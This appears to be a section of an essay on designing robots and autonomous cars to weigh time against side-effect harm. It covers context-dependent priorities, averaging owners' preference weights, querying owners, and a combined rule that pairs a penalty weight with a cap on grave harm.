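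The planner solves the problem separately for each order and then joins the plans. This can leave the robot stuck, for instance when one plan sends it into the coral zone and the other sends it straight back out. The last step of the method finds such places and revises the plans of the less important contexts. With this step, the robot reached its goal in every trial in all three test settings, compared with 83 to 95 per cent of trials without it.

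The results were weaker when the robot had to learn from examples which context applied where. It reached the goal in about 97 per cent of trials in two settings but only 63 per cent in a taxi simulation. A robot that misreads the context follows the wrong order of priorities. Rustagi and colleagues suggest that a car should put travel time first on a highway, because highways are typically free of pedestrians. But Waymo cars have entered closed freeway lanes, where putting travel time first could be dangerous if a car fails to notice the cones. Rustagi and colleagues' example for construction zones is also debatable, since it ranks avoiding uneven surfaces above pedestrian safety. They acknowledge that choosing the order is an ethical question as well as a technical one.

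There is good evidence that people's priorities depend on the situation. Managers changed how much accuracy they gave up for a worker's enjoyment when the stakes changed, and people judged the war dilemma differently when the soldiers had volunteered. But these were changes in the rate at which people traded one goal against another. A designer who wants to reproduce them could keep the contexts and give each one its own λ instead of a strict order.

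### When owners disagree

Suppose two people share the robot, and their exchange rates are 0.5 and 10 minutes per tile. The first wants A and the second wants C. With the average, 5.25, the robot takes B. By their own reckoning, this leaves the first person the equivalent of 2 minutes worse off than A would, and the second 4 minutes worse off than C would. That is a decent compromise. In general, if $n$ people all experience the same delay and the same damage,

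$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(T + \lambda_i H\big) = n\,\big(T + \bar\lambda H\big),$$

so the average weight $\bar\lambda$ minimises the total cost to the group, provided a minute counts equally for everyone. (That proviso matters. People who have plenty of time will name a high λ in minutes, and averaging in pounds could give a different answer.)

A third person might accept no dirt at all. No finite λ describes this person, and an infinite λ makes the average infinite, so this person alone decides every question. Leaving them out gives them no say. The median avoids the arithmetic problem as long as fewer than half the group refuse, but it does not reflect how strongly the rest object. No method of averaging settles whether one person's refusal should bind the others, so the designer has to decide that openly.

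When the damage is to the owner's own rug, there is little reason to average people's preferences. Each owner can have a personal setting, although the factory default may still influence it.

When the harm falls on other people, such as neighbours, the owner shouldn't decide how much risk they bear. A group can agree on a cap for such harms and leave owners free to choose any setting below it. In the earlier example of ten people with caps from one tile to ten, a common cap of two tiles satisfies nine of them. Groups often can't agree unanimously, though. In Tianjin, many people didn't find even the smallest risk in the survey easy to accept from self-driving cars, so any cap that lets the cars drive will be too loose for a large minority. Someone with public authority has to choose the cap and justify it.

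The robot can also ask the owner, but it doesn't need to do so often, because earlier choices narrow the range of λ. An owner who weighs time against harm and chose B in the original room has a λ between 1 and 8. For any λ in that range, a detour of 10 seconds per tile is worthwhile and one of 20 minutes per tile is not, so the robot can decide both cases without asking. If B takes 28 minutes, the best route changes from A to C at λ = 3.3. The robot should then ask, because the owner's λ could be on either side of that value.

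Anand and Saisubramanian's method chooses where the robot should ask questions and in what form. It favours places where the robot's model of the damage has been most wrong, and it accounts for the effort each kind of answer requires. It assumes that people answer immediately and accurately. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt that assumption and to keep the questions few.

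### A cap on grave harm and a weight below it

The evidence so far suggests a combined rule. People mostly seem to weigh minor damage against the gain, while for grave harm a limit is at least plausible. A designer could therefore minimise

$$T(x) + \lambda H(x) + \Lambda G(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x) \le g,$$

where $H$ is minor damage, $G$ is the probability of grave harm, $\Lambda$ is the weight on that harm and $g$ is the cap. The weight still applies below the cap, because otherwise the robot would use up its whole allowance of risk to save a second. If no option meets the cap, the robot stops and asks.

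Suppose a cat is asleep beside route B in the original room, with λ = 2. The chance of injuring it is 50 in a billion on B and 1 in a billion on A and C. With $\Lambda$ at 200 million minutes per injury and $g$ at 10 in a billion, the cap rules out B, and the robot takes A, whose total is 22.2 minutes against 30.2 for C. The weights alone would also lead to A, since the risk adds 10 minutes to B and brings it to 28. The two rules give different answers when B saves enough time. If A and C each took an hour, the robot would pass the cat under the weights alone but go round the rug under the combined rule.

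The designer has to sort harms by their consequences, not by the robot's actions. Most people in the household survey tolerated water on a wall. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) mentions a cleaning robot that sprays water on power sockets. The action is the same, but water on a wall belongs under the penalty weight and water on a socket under the cap. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* similarly supplements its scale of penalties with a separate refinement to prevent harm to humans.

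$g$ should be set according to the total risk across the whole fleet. If ten million runs a day each used an allowance of a ten-in-a-billion chance of injuring a cat, they would injure one every ten days on average.

Caps can conflict with each other. A car might have one limit on collision risk and another on crossing a line of cones, and be unable to meet both when a lorry skids towards it. Tercan and Prabhu describe checking whether any plan meets the most important cap, then adding the next, and stopping when no plan meets them all. If the collision limit ranks first, the car crosses the cones. They also found that a popular way of learning such ordered thresholds performs very poorly in most cases. One difficulty is that the right action can depend on what has already happened, such as how much of an allowance the agent has used.

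No study has yet tested this rule on people who use agents. To justify the weight, researchers would need to have each person choose repeatedly between real delays and specific minor damage. To justify the cap, they would need to ask the same people whether they would accept grave risks for gains far larger than a few minutes saved. The studies should include bystanders as well as owners, since bystanders bear much of the risk.

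A single penalty that rises steeply with the harm is also a serious alternative to the rule. To decide between them, researchers would have to test which better predicts choices that involve very large gains and weren't used for fitting. If the steep penalty predicted better, a regulator might still want a cap, because an inspector can check it. The designer would then be imposing the cap for public accountability, and shouldn't describe it as what owners prefer.
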